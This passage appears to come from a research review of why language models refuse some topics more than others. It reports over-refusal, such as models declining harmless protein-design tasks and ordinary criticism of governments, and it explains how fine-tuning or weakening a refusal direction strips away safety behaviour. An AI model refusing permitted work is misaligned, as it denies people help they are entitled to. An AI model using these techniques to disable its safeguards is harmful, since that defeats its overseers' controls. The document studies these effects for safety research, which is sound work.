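The last column is Youden's *J*, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. Here it is

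*J* = refusal rate on dual-use requests − refusal rate on harmless requests,

with the rates written as fractions. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing.

Weidener and colleagues think that a raw refusal rate ranks models wrongly because it combines useful refusals with mistaken ones. Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall rate but barely distinguishes a human protein from a toxin. Grok 4.20 is only seventh of the 19 models by overall rate, yet it separates the two levels best. The overall rate can also mislead within one model family. It rose from 75% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 91% for Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request. Of the 23 requests that only the newer model usually refused, 21 were harmless and two were borderline.

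*J* also has a weakness, because it counts refusing a dual-use request as correct. The dual-use requests in the main test keep a legitimate research setting. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be the basis of an antidote, so a biologist might well prefer Gemini's results to Grok's.

Refusal rates within biology varied with the type of task as well as the target, so a single figure for the topic would hide these differences. For harmless human proteins, the Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. The pattern was different for GPT-5.5, which refused 97% of requests to write analysis scripts and 57% of those about structure prediction across all three levels.

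However, the Claude results are poor evidence about safety fine-tuning. Nearly all of these refusals cited safety policy in similar terms, and in a follow-up test most of them came from a filter on Anthropic's service rather than the model. That may help explain the contrast with *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, in which Claude Opus 4.6 declined only half of the requests about indiscriminate weapons. That study left blocked requests out of its rates by topic, while Weidener and colleagues counted them as refusals.

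A model that over-refuses heavily on one topic isn't necessarily cautious in general. Kimi K2.6 refused 92% of the harmless protein requests but gave unsafe answers to 18.6% of the requests in Li and colleagues' test of harmful compliance.

### Subject matter and intent

The topics that models refuse most when requests are harmful are often, but not always, the ones they over-refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* and DUAL-Bench both use Llama Guard's categories, so their rankings can be compared, though only loosely because they used different models and requests. Self-harm, violent crimes and sex-related crimes rank high in both. Child sexual exploitation and weapons drew many refusals when models only had to describe a picture, but ranked in the lower half for harmful requests. Models refused most harmful requests about privacy and intellectual property, but were fairly willing to describe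 pictures that mentioned them.

We would expect a partial match if models reacted largely to subject matter. The user's request in DUAL-Bench never changes, so a refusal must come from the text in the picture. Ren and colleagues conclude that models rely on coarse signs of risk instead of judging what the user wants. A small experiment posted on an online forum, *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more*, suggests the same. Its author asked four Claude and Gemini models to rewrite harmful requests as safe ones, a harmless task, and some refused more often when the prompt gave AI safety research as the purpose. A model that judges intent should refuse less when given a good purpose, but the models that refused more may have treated the phrase as another sign of a sensitive subject.

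The biology results suggest that models differ greatly in this respect. Only the target protein differs within each set, so *J* mostly measures sensitivity to subject matter. The 15 openly harmful requests better test whether models respond to intent, because they involve the same dangerous proteins as the dual-use requests but have a harmful aim. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the dual-use requests and 96% of the openly harmful ones, and Nemotron 3 Super refused 7% and 89%. Both models score poorly on *J* but seem to respond strongly to the user's intent.

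Grok 4.20 refused 82% and 100%, so the dangerous protein alone was usually enough to trigger a refusal. GPT-5.4 Mini even refused a smaller share of the openly harmful requests than of the dual-use ones. These comparisons are rough because there were only 15 openly harmful requests, and Weidener and colleagues identified refusals of those requests by searching for set phrases, which can miss hedged refusals. However, these limitations are unlikely to explain gaps of around 80 points.

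### Drawing the line inside a topic

If a model can tell a harmful request from a harmless one on the same subject, developers don't have to refuse or allow the whole topic. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should decide which requests within a topic to refuse, depending on where the model will be used. A civics tutor and a public-sector assistant might run on the same base model but need different limits on political requests. Both should answer factual questions about an election, even if one or both must refuse to write targeted propaganda about it.

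On any topic, an ideal model refuses every request the developer wants refused and answers the rest. Training on refusals makes a model more likely to refuse the requests it should, but also more likely to refuse similar requests that are harmless.

Their experiments show that this spillover can be large. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse about 40,000 manipulative political requests. Its refusal rate on new requests of this kind rose from 9% to 85%. But its refusal rate on the harmless requests from XSTest, most of which have nothing to do with politics, also rose, from 2% to 74%.

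To reduce over-refusal, López-Ávila and colleagues wrote harmless counterparts to harmful political requests on the same subjects and added about 5,000 of these, with helpful answers, to the training data. They tested the result on 1,539 new pairs of harmful and harmless requests, using a version of the model with a milder over-refusal problem than the one described above. Refusals of the harmless requests fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 92% to 88%.

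Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the harm. Four more propaganda leaflets per 100 requests may be tolerable, but the same increase in compliance with requests about biological weapons would not be. The experiments also cover only one topic and rely mainly on one small model, so the tradeoff could be quite different for other topics or models.

Politics is a useful test case because models both comply with harmful political requests and refuse harmless ones. Zeng and colleagues found that political persuasion was among the topics models refused least. But *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, an assessment by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that Claude Opus 4 declined to write material criticising governments, partly because it might be inflammatory. Such criticism is ordinary political speech in a democracy, and raising the refusal rate for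 politics as a whole would make models refuse it more often.

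## The view that refusals follow the topics covered in training

The simplest explanation for the gaps between topics is that the safety training data covers some topics more than others. A model trained on thousands of refused requests about violence and a few dozen about legal advice will probably refuse requests about violence more reliably. This explanation requires no unusual assumptions about how models learn. If it is correct, writing more examples for the weak topics should narrow the gaps.

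This view is hard to check because developers rarely release their safety training data. Researchers have had to look for indirect signs in finished models or train small models on public data whose topics they can count.

### Which topics lose safety first

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, from October 2023, contains an early version of the idea. Companies that build on a language model often train it further on their own material, and this can weaken its refusals even when the material is harmless. The researchers further trained Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and also trained Llama 2 on a set of questions about images. They tested the models before and after this training with 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 (harmless)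 to 5 (most harmful).

Safety fell more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other topics in all five combinations of model and dataset. With only thirty requests per topic, one such result could be due to chance, but the same four topics are unlikely to come out worst all five times by chance.

The researchers suspected that the developers' safety data might cover some topics more heavily than others. The further training was the same for every topic, so refusals that weakened more may have been weaker to begin with. For example, a model trained heavily to refuse hate speech and only lightly to refuse fraud would lose its fraud refusals more easily. The researchers also suggested that the imbalance between topics might instead be in the pretraining text, and left open which explanation was right.

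A year later, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in newer models in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They mainly tested a repair that averages a model's weights from before and after further training. But they also looked at which topics the models became less safe on when they trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on reasoning problems or doctor-patient conversations.

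The reasoning problems raised Llama 3's harmful compliance from 1% to 12%, and the medical conversations raised it to 39%. Qwen2.5's harmful compliance rose from 9% to 18% with the reasoning problems and to 12% with the medical conversations. The table compares the weakest topics with those from 2023.

| Model | Harmless further training | Weakest topics afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo | General instructions; for Llama 2, also questions about images | Malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning |
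| Llama 3 8B | Reasoning problems or medical conversations | Malware, fraud, political campaigning |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reasoning problems or medical conversations | Fraud, political campaigning |

Fraud was also a weak topic, along with privacy, for three models studied in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025). However, the data used to train these models further was not all harmless.

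Refusals on fraud and political campaigning were weak in models from Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba, which presumably did not share their safety data. The three companies could have neglected the same topics anyway, since they probably had similar ideas about which harms were most serious. But the same pattern would appear if models found it harder to learn to refuse requests on these topics, however many examples a developer supplied. Farn and colleagues suggest only that some topics may be especially vulnerable regardless of the model or the further training.

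The agreement between the first two studies is also not fully independent, because Farn and colleagues used the same 330 requests as the first study, from the published HEx-PHI test. If the test's 30 fraud requests happen to read more like ordinary business writing than its 30 requests about child abuse, any model whose refusals weaken will comply with the fraud requests first.

The newer results make one alternative explanation less likely, which is that the writing tasks in general instruction sets specifically encourage a model to write scam emails and campaign leaflets. Medical conversations contain far fewer writing tasks, yet refusals on fraud and campaigning were still among the weakest after training on them.

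The 2023 work also provides weak evidence about the effect of the number of safety examples. The researchers repeated GPT-3.5 Turbo's training on Alpaca with safety examples mixed in. Without any, 31.8% of its answers got the worst harmfulness score. The rate fell to 21.8% with 250 safety examples and 19.7% with 500, but it was 22.1% with 1,000. The first few hundred examples clearly helped, and the rest apparently did nothing. These rates cover all 11 topics together, so the weak topics might have followed a different pattern.

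### Topics in earlier datasets

Xie and colleagues counted how often each topic appeared in ten safety datasets that predate SORRY-Bench. GPT-4 sorted the requests into their 44 topics. Four of the researchers read the requests that fitted none of these topics and revised the list, repeating this until nobody wanted further changes.

The datasets had far more requests about fraud, sexual content, social stereotypes and hacking than an even spread would have. They had roughly a third as many requests about self-harm as about fraud. Requests about crimes involving animals and privacy violations were also scarce, and only a few of the datasets covered legal advice or political campaigning at all.

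These datasets were built to test models, so they are indirect evidence about training. But the people who write safety training data may well overlook the same topics as the people who write tests. If so, those gaps would help explain why models so readily give legal advice and write campaign material.

This view fits other topics badly. Fraud was among the best represented topics in the datasets, yet it was among the first topics on which every model above lost safety. Recent models refuse self-harm requests more than almost any others, although self-harm was among the worst represented topics. Either training data have a rather different mix of topics from tests, or something besides coverage strongly affects refusals.

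### A comparison with known training data

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) provide the most direct evidence, because they knew exactly what their models had learned from. They started with versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B that no longer had their built-in refusals and gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of requests on three standard tests. They then trained these models to be safe using DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

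They took the pairs from two public datasets, Ji and colleagues' PKU-SafeRLHF and an older one from Anthropic, and had to throw most of them away. In 82% of the pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a model acting as judge rated even the preferred answer unsafe, because annotators had only marked which of the two answers was safer. In 87% of the pairs from Anthropic's dataset, annotators had rejected a safe answer for being unhelpful. Training on one such pair would reward a model for offering to help find a senator's home address and penalise a polite refusal.

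Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. Counting a dataset's requests on a topic can therefore greatly overstate how much a model trained on it learns to refuse them.

GPT-4o-mini sorted the remaining training requests and the requests in the three tests into the same 11 categories plus a leftover group. The tests were SORRY-Bench, HEx-PHI and AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful instructions. The table lists the categories by their share of the training data. Its last two columns give the percentage of harmful answers across the three models after standard DPO and after a modified version described below.

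| Category | Share of training (%) | Share of tests (%) | Harmful, standard DPO | Harmful, modified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4 | 17.3 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activity | 26.1 | 24.8 | 21.6 | 2.6 |
| Physical harm | 12.2 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6 | 4.4 | 51.8 | 32.1 |
| Privacy violation | 10.0 | 3.4 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| Economic harm | 3.4 | 7.6 | 32.6 | 8.2 |
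| Fraud and deception | 2.5 | 6.4 | 36.2 | 4.5 |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1 | 3.9 | 19.3 | 9.3 |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1 | 11.8 | 24.2 | 3.8 |
| Political campaigning | 1.7 | 3.9 | 43.5 | 15.0 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3 | 3.2 | 42.3 | 18.7 |
| Sexual abuse of children | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Seven of the categories each made up less than 5% of the training requests. Together they accounted for 14% of the training data but 39% of the tests. After standard DPO, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of requests in these seven categories, compared with 16.5% in the others.

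The second figure, for well-covered topics, includes the leftover group, which is not really a topic and has the highest rate in the table. Without that group, the figure would be about 14%, less than half the rate for thinly covered topics. Excluding professional advice and the leftover group, the four topics that lost safety first in 2023 have the highest rates here. All four except malware had rates above 30%, and none of the four made up more than 3.4% of the training data.

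This is good evidence for the coverage view, but two rows don't fit. Child sexual abuse had the least coverage, but the models gave no harmful answers about it. Illegal activity made up more than a quarter of the training data, yet the models still gave harmful answers to over a fifth of requests about it.

The first exception, child sexual abuse, greatly weakens the overall pattern. Across the other ten named categories, the rank correlation between thin coverage and harmful answers is about 0.8, where 0 means the two orderings are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. Including that category lowers the correlation to about 0.3.

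Perhaps the models learned to refuse requests about child abuse from examples about other serious harms, or kept some reluctance from their original training. The tests contain only about 23 requests on the subject, but a rate of zero across three models is unlikely to be luck. The "illegal activity" label covers crimes ranging from shoplifting to smuggling, so a model could be trained on thousands of examples under this label but few about the particular crimes in the tests.

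Kumar and colleagues report how often the models gave harmful answers before safety training for whole tests, but not for each topic. Some of the differences in the table may therefore have existed before that training.

The test requests also differed from the training requests in more than topic. A simple classifier could tell the two sets apart with a score of at least 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models may have handled some topics better because the wording was more familiar. Errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, are a smaller concern. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 answers, and nearly all its errors were unsafe answers labeled safe, so the true rates of harmful compliance are probably a little higher than measured.

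### Better results from the same examples

Kumar and colleagues made this comparison to test a modified training method. It used the same examples and almost the same number of training steps, but presented the examples roughly from easy to hard.

To find out how hard an example was, they had the untrained model answer the request and then measured how similar its answer was to the safe and unsafe answers in the pair:

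margin = similarity to the safe answer − similarity to the unsafe answer.

A large positive margin means that the model already tends towards the safe answer, so the example is easy. They sorted all the examples by this margin, split them into three equal groups, and trained the model on one group after another. Within each group, training began with the easiest examples and gradually added harder ones. The share of the group available at step *t* out of *T* was roughly √(*t*/*T*), so half the examples were available after a quarter of the steps and about 71% after half of them.

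They also changed the reference model, the copy against which DPO measures how far the model has shifted towards the safe answers. Standard DPO keeps this copy fixed throughout training. They instead replaced it with the newly trained model after each group, so that training on the next group started from what the model had already learned.

The rate of harmful answers in the thinly covered categories fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, below the 16.5% in the well-covered categories after standard DPO. A model can therefore be safer on a topic with few examples than another model is on a topic with many. The models declined at most about 1% of XSTest's harmless requests, so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything.

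So coverage does not determine how safe a model will be on a topic, but it may still affect how topics compare. Harmful answers also fell in the well-covered categories, from 16.5% to 4.4%. The thinly covered categories had 1.8 times as many harmful answers as the well-covered ones before the change and 1.7 times as many after it.

The modified training removed almost the same share of harmful answers in both groups, 75% and 73%, although Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the gain in percentage points was largest where coverage was thinnest, at 22 points compared with 12. If we again leave out the group that isn't clearly harmful, the share for the well-covered topics rises to about 84%, and the ratio between the two groups grows from 2.2 to 3.3, so by this measure better training made the models much safer but no more consistent across topics.

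The remaining harmful answers suggest that some topics are also harder than others. Six of the thinly covered categories each made up between 1.3% and 3.4% of the training data, but their final rates of harmful answers differ widely. Malware and fraud ended at 3.8% and 4.5%, both lower than privacy, which had several times as many examples. Political campaigning and professional advice ended at 15.0% and 18.7%.

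Most requests for malware or a scam are plainly criminal, but harmful requests for legal advice or a campaign speech tend to look like ordinary work. A model may therefore need more than a few dozen examples to recognise them. This would also explain why finished models do badly on advice and politics in tests, whatever their developers trained them on.

The easy-to-hard order accounted for only part of the improvement. With standard DPO, the rate of harmful answers averaged 23.5% across the three tests and all topics. Ordering the examples from easy to hard in a fixed sequence lowered it to about 19.3%, and introducing harder examples gradually, without the three stages, lowered it to 13.8%. The full method lowered it to 9.9%. These figures aren't broken down by topic, so it's unclear which change helped the thinly covered topics most.

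Kumar and colleagues also trained two models with the full method on half, three-quarters or all of the examples. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers across the three tests.

| Model | Half the data | Three-quarters | All the data | Standard DPO, all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 10 | 11 | 24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46 | 16 | 4 | 33 |

Doubling the data made no real difference for Llama, but for Qwen it cut the rate by more than 90%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact numbers could easily change. Still, Llama seems to have stopped improving after half the examples, while Qwen needed many more. The coverage a topic needs may vary widely between models, which could be one reason developers' weakest topics differ.

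This experiment removed examples from all topics at random, so it tested the effect of the total amount of data, not of the balance between topics. A better test of the coverage view would add examples on one weak topic and keep everything else the same, or leave a topic out, as some researchers have done to study transfer.

### The answers a model learns

Training examples on the same topic can also differ in how well their effects survive further training. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) proposed that safety fades during further training largely because models learn stock refusals. About half of Llama 3 8B's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". Such an answer has little to do with the particular request, and the researchers argue that this makes it easy to learn and easy to overwrite.

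In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or an unrelated fixed sentence. The model learned both almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, as though the refusal were another string of words to memorise. It did not learn comparably well when the answers were written individually for each request.

They then trained three models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests. The harmful requests and the coverage of each topic were the same for all three models. Only the answers differed, ranging from stock refusals to natural explanations of why the request was harmful. Afterwards, they trained all three models further on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on AdvBench before and after this last step.

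| Model | Stock refusals, before | Stock refusals, after | Explanations, before | Explanations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49 | 75 | 29 | 59 |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | 87 | 11 | 70 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42 | 80 | 35 | 61 |

After the further training, all three models were 16 to 19 points safer with explanations than with stock refusals, but part of that gap existed beforehand. For Qwen2.5, the rate of harmful answers rose slightly more with explanations than with stock refusals, by 30 points compared with 26. Llama 3 is the clearest case of a model that retained more of its safety with explanations, as its rate rose by 26 points instead of 38. Even the safest model gave harmful answers to more than half the requests.

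These results weaken the inference from 2023. If a model loses its safety on fraud first, the cause could be too few training examples about fraud or examples with formulaic answers. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that refusal style varies by topic in finished models. Nobody seems to have checked whether the topics with the most formulaic refusals lose safety first, and Zhang and colleagues' main results combine all topics.

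### High refusal from a few examples per topic

If uneven coverage causes uneven refusals, training on many topics should produce high refusal rates on all of them. An October 2026 experiment on models that can read images had this result with surprisingly few training examples.

In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) studied requests to point at something in a picture. The model answers with the coordinates of a point or a box, which a robot or another program can act on. For example, a user might ask it to mark the object in a room that would be easiest to steal. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, refused an average of 63% of directly harmful requests when the answer was text, but only 19% when the answer was a location.

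Shayegani and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on 120 refusals mixed with about 2,900 harmless examples. Its refusal rate rose from 10% to 97% on harmful pointing requests, and from 15% to 93% on requests that relied on social stereotypes, such as picking out the criminal in a group of strangers. After training, the model refused at high rates in all 15 categories of direct harm and all nine categories of bias.

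Of the 120 refusals, 70 concerned direct harm, an average of fewer than five for each of the 15 categories. This is only limited evidence that a model can learn to refuse a topic reliably without hundreds of examples, because this model had already been through safety training and refused 78% of the same harmful requests when it could answer in text. The new examples mostly taught it to extend those refusals to a new kind of answer. Training a model to refuse from scratch, as Kumar and colleagues did, may take much more data.

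Coverage of different forms of answer did matter. When Shayegani and colleagues kept only the 20 refusals of requests for text answers and removed the pointing examples that concerned safety, the model refused more text requests on direct harm. But it refused at most 3% of harmful pointing requests in any of their three tests, which was worse than before the training. Extensive practice in refusing the same subjects in text did not help when the answer took a different form. A dataset balanced by topic could therefore still leave large gaps.

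The results were less even on a third set of 164 requests about robot safety, which was not in the training data. The refusal rate for pointing rose from 5% to 69% overall. The model refused 97% of requests that would harm a person, but only 64% of those that would damage property and 59% of those that would damage the robot itself. The lower rates could reflect a gap in coverage, if the training examples had little to do with broken machines. But a model that had learned to weigh the harm would show the same pattern, because damaging a robot is much less serious than injuring someone.

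## The view that models learn one general habit of refusing

Safety training may strengthen a single tendency to refuse any request that seems harmful enough, rather than teach a model about harm one topic at a time. On this view, refusal rates differ between topics because the model classifies some topics as more harmful than others. This would explain the biggest exception to the coverage view, the models that gave no harmful answers about child sexual abuse although less than 1% of their safety examples concerned it.

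The strictest version of the view fits into one rule:

refuse *x* if *h*(*x*) > *c*,

where *h*(*x*) is how harmful the request *x* seems to the model and *c* is a cut-off that safety training lowers. The topic affects only *h*. If the rule is right, safety examples on one topic should make a model safer on the others, and a more cautious model should simply refuse further down the same list of topics.

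### Refusals before safety training

If safety training only strengthens a habit of refusing, models should refuse some harmful requests even before that training. In 2024, researchers sent 100 harmful requests to three small base models and to their chat versions. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%.

A base model can refuse harmful requests because it continues text in a plausible way, and an assistant would plausibly decline a shocking request. Web text since late 2022 also contains many of ChatGPT's refusals, which two of the three models may have learned from. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, learned from text that predates ChatGPT and still refused 48% of the requests. However, its refusals often stated that it did not understand the request or did not know how to carry it out. People often write such replies online, so some of these refusals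 may have little to do with harm.

The figure also depends heavily on the choice of models. Pythia 12B, another base model from before ChatGPT, refused only 13% of harmful requests.

If the habit of refusing already exists, strengthening it shouldn't take many examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 1 and Falcon base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. They drew the harmful requests at random from a public Anthropic collection, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the safe answers, most of which were refusals.

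Without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. With 2,000, the model also wrongly treated as unsafe more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest. We would expect this over-refusal from a general habit of refusing, since few of the safety examples can have concerned topics like killing weeds or shooting photos.

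The model also seems to have been able to recognize some harmful content before it learned to refuse. Without any safety examples in its training, it tended to give a safe answer when Bianchi and colleagues asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it often complied when they told it to write an argument for the same claim.

This experiment is now three years old and has two weaknesses as evidence for a single habit. Bianchi and colleagues did not label their test requests by harm category, so we can't rule out that a few hundred examples were enough for common topics but too few for rare ones. The grammatical form of the examples also mattered, which it would not if the models had learned a general habit. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I...?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") more often than models trained on instructions did.

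### A direction for refusal

The best-known evidence for a single habit comes from inside the models. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each fragment as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Researchers treat such a list as a vector, which has a length and a direction like an arrow on a map. To find a refusal direction, they average the activations for a set of harmful requests, average those for a set of harmless ones, and subtract:

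*r* = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless).

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and the harmless ones (1, −1), the direction would be (4, 3). Subtracting the averages cancels out whatever the two sets have in common and leaves what tends to differ between them.

The usual way to compare two directions *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

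cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*),

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching numbers. It is 1 for directions that are the same, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The directions (4, 3) and (3, 4) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while (4, 3) and (−3, 4) have a similarity of 0. Two random directions among thousands of numbers nearly always have a similarity close to 0, so even 0.4 indicates that two directions have something in common.

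Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one such direction strongly influences refusal in chat models. Strengthening it, which researchers call steering, makes a model refuse even harmless requests, and weakening it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. Steering shows that the direction affects refusals and isn't merely a by-product of them.

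The direction also seems to exist before safety training. When researchers steered the three base models with the refusal directions of their chat versions, the base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests. The base and chat models matched closely for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B but less closely for LLaMA 1, which later training may have changed more.

Most of this work used models from 2024 or earlier, but newer models also show signs of a simple internal signal for refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would refuse, using a single activation from before the model had written anything. In tests on seven models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 12B, the classifier's confident predictions were reliable enough to replace checking the model's actual words. This suggests that the decision is easy to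 detect in the model's activations, but it does not establish that a single direction produces it.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

The early experiments pooled all harmful requests, so they could hardly have found different directions for different topics. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) distinguished 11 kinds of request that a model should not simply fulfil. Some were harmful, such as requests for hate speech or help with crimes. Others were incomplete or ambiguous, exceeded the model's abilities, or assumed that the model is a person. The researchers computed a direction for each kind from 32 requests of that kind and 32 harmless ones.

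The table gives some of the cosine similarities for Gemma 2 9B. The columns are the four broad groups of topics in SORRY-Bench.

| | Hate speech | Crime | Inappropriate topics | Professional advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Crime | 0.92 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Professional advice | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
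| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

These differences are larger than sampling noise alone would explain. Directions computed from different samples of crime requests had an average similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.92 between the directions for crime and hate speech.

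Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has many distinct directions, but the largest differences are between refusing something harmful and declining for some other reason, such as not understanding the question. The directions for the four harmful groups, which matter most for comparing topics, are much more similar to each other. Of these four, the direction for professional advice, the topic that models refuse least, is the least similar to the others and the most similar to the directions for refusals unrelated to harm.

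The similarity between the four harmful groups' directions may be somewhat inflated. All four groups come from the same dataset, and the researchers compared them with harmless requests from a different one, WildGuardMix, so any difference in style between the datasets is part of all four directions. A direction computed from harmful requests in WildGuardMix had similarities of only 0.51 to 0.73 with those four directions.

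Joad and colleagues then steered three models with each direction in turn. They used 200 test requests, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. At the highest strength, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful requests and 93% of the harmless ones. The researchers describe the directions as a shared control knob for refusal.

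Steering a model so strongly that it refuses almost everything can't reveal much about differences between the directions, as Joad and colleagues partly acknowledge. At a moderate strength, the four harmful groups' directions made Gemma refuse 60% to 82% of the harmless requests, while the four other directions in the table made it refuse 38% to 40%. The direction for professional advice produced the 82% rate, the highest of all 11. So Gemma's low refusal rate on advice probably comes from something earlier failing to activate the refusal direction for that topic, rather than from the direction being weak.

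The opposite test showed more clearly that a single habit does not explain every refusal. When the researchers weakened a direction drawn from safety requests, the three models largely stopped refusing requests on harmful topics, but they still declined 11% to 49% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities, or that treated them as people.

### What the parts have in common

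Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out why different directions have such similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature may respond to something recognisable, such as threats or requests to transcribe audio. For each of the 11 kinds of refusal, the researchers listed the 1,000 features (out of 16,384) that were most often active for refused harmful requests and least often active for answered harmless ones. In the middle layer they examined, 893 features were on all 11 lists.

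Lists that long must include many features that separate the two sets only weakly, so the overlap probably exaggerates how much the kinds of refusal share. Steering provides better evidence of a common core. Steering with only the top ten features for any one kind of refusal increased refusals in general, while random features had a much weaker effect.

The remaining features seem to influence the wording. Joad and colleagues asked a steered model how to steal money from an old lady. When they used the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it replied that an AI isn't capable of stealing. When they used the direction for professional advice, it raised a moral objection and then said "I am not a lawyer, and I cannot provide legal advice". These differences were small among the four harmful groups, though. Gemma gave safety or ethics as its reason in at least 72% of cases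 when steered with any of those groups' directions.

The researchers also checked whether the directions only reflect the topic of a request. They rewrote requests to keep the same topic but call for a different kind of refusal, then recomputed the direction. Rewriting harmful requests as ones beyond the model's abilities increased the number of refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. But two of the six kinds of rewriting had no such effect, and three others had small ones (for example, from 26 to 33). The reason for refusing appears to matter more than the topic, but not by much in these results.

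*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) tests the idea about wording more directly. The experiment started with ten questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt is. Gemma 2 9B already declined these, usually by saying it was only a language model. The researchers then added a direction computed from dangerous requests, such as those about weapons and drugs.

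The model still declined more than 80% of the questions but used different words. Terms such as "harmful", "illegal" and "dangerous" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 text fragments, while random directions of the same strength kept them at about 1 to 2. The smaller Gemma 2 2B showed a similar shift. In the reverse experiment, the direction for questions about the model only raised phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.2 to 2.8 in refusals of dangerous requests.

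This supports the idea that a direction can encode the wording of a refusal as well as the decision to refuse. But Khindkar and Povarova also found that weakening the features for one of the two kinds of refusal sharply reduced that kind and left the other almost unchanged. They therefore think two separate mechanisms are more likely than two detectors that feed a common one. This result is tentative because they used only 10 to 20 test questions of each kind, in one model family. They also compared danger with questions about the model, two topics that differ much more than, say, fraud and hate speech.

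### Recognising harm and refusing

Researchers usually calculate a refusal direction by comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. Because the two groups differ in both harmfulness and the model's response, the direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

Joad and colleagues separated refusal from harmfulness by comparing harmless requests that Gemma refused with harmless ones that it answered. If the standard direction simply represented refusing, the direction found from this comparison should have been much like it, but their similarity was only about 0.1.

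Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for harmfulness and refusal at different positions in the prompt. They compared activations at the last fragment of the user's request with those at the end of the prompt, after the formatting markers that the chat software adds. They included harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

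At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harm. A harmful request that the model went on to answer still looked like other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by behaviour, and the same request now looked like the harmless ones that the model answered. It seems that the model first registers how harmful a request is and then settles on a response, and that the second step can go wrong when the first has gone right. (On this point the two studies don't fit together perfectly. Joad and colleagues measured close to the end of the prompt, where refusals of harmless and harmful requests should have looked more alike.)

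Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the two signals have different effects. They gave models a harmless request and asked whether it could cause harm, so the correct answer was "No". Steering with a direction taken from the end of the request changed many answers to "Certainly", as if the models now judged the request harmful. Steering with the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No".

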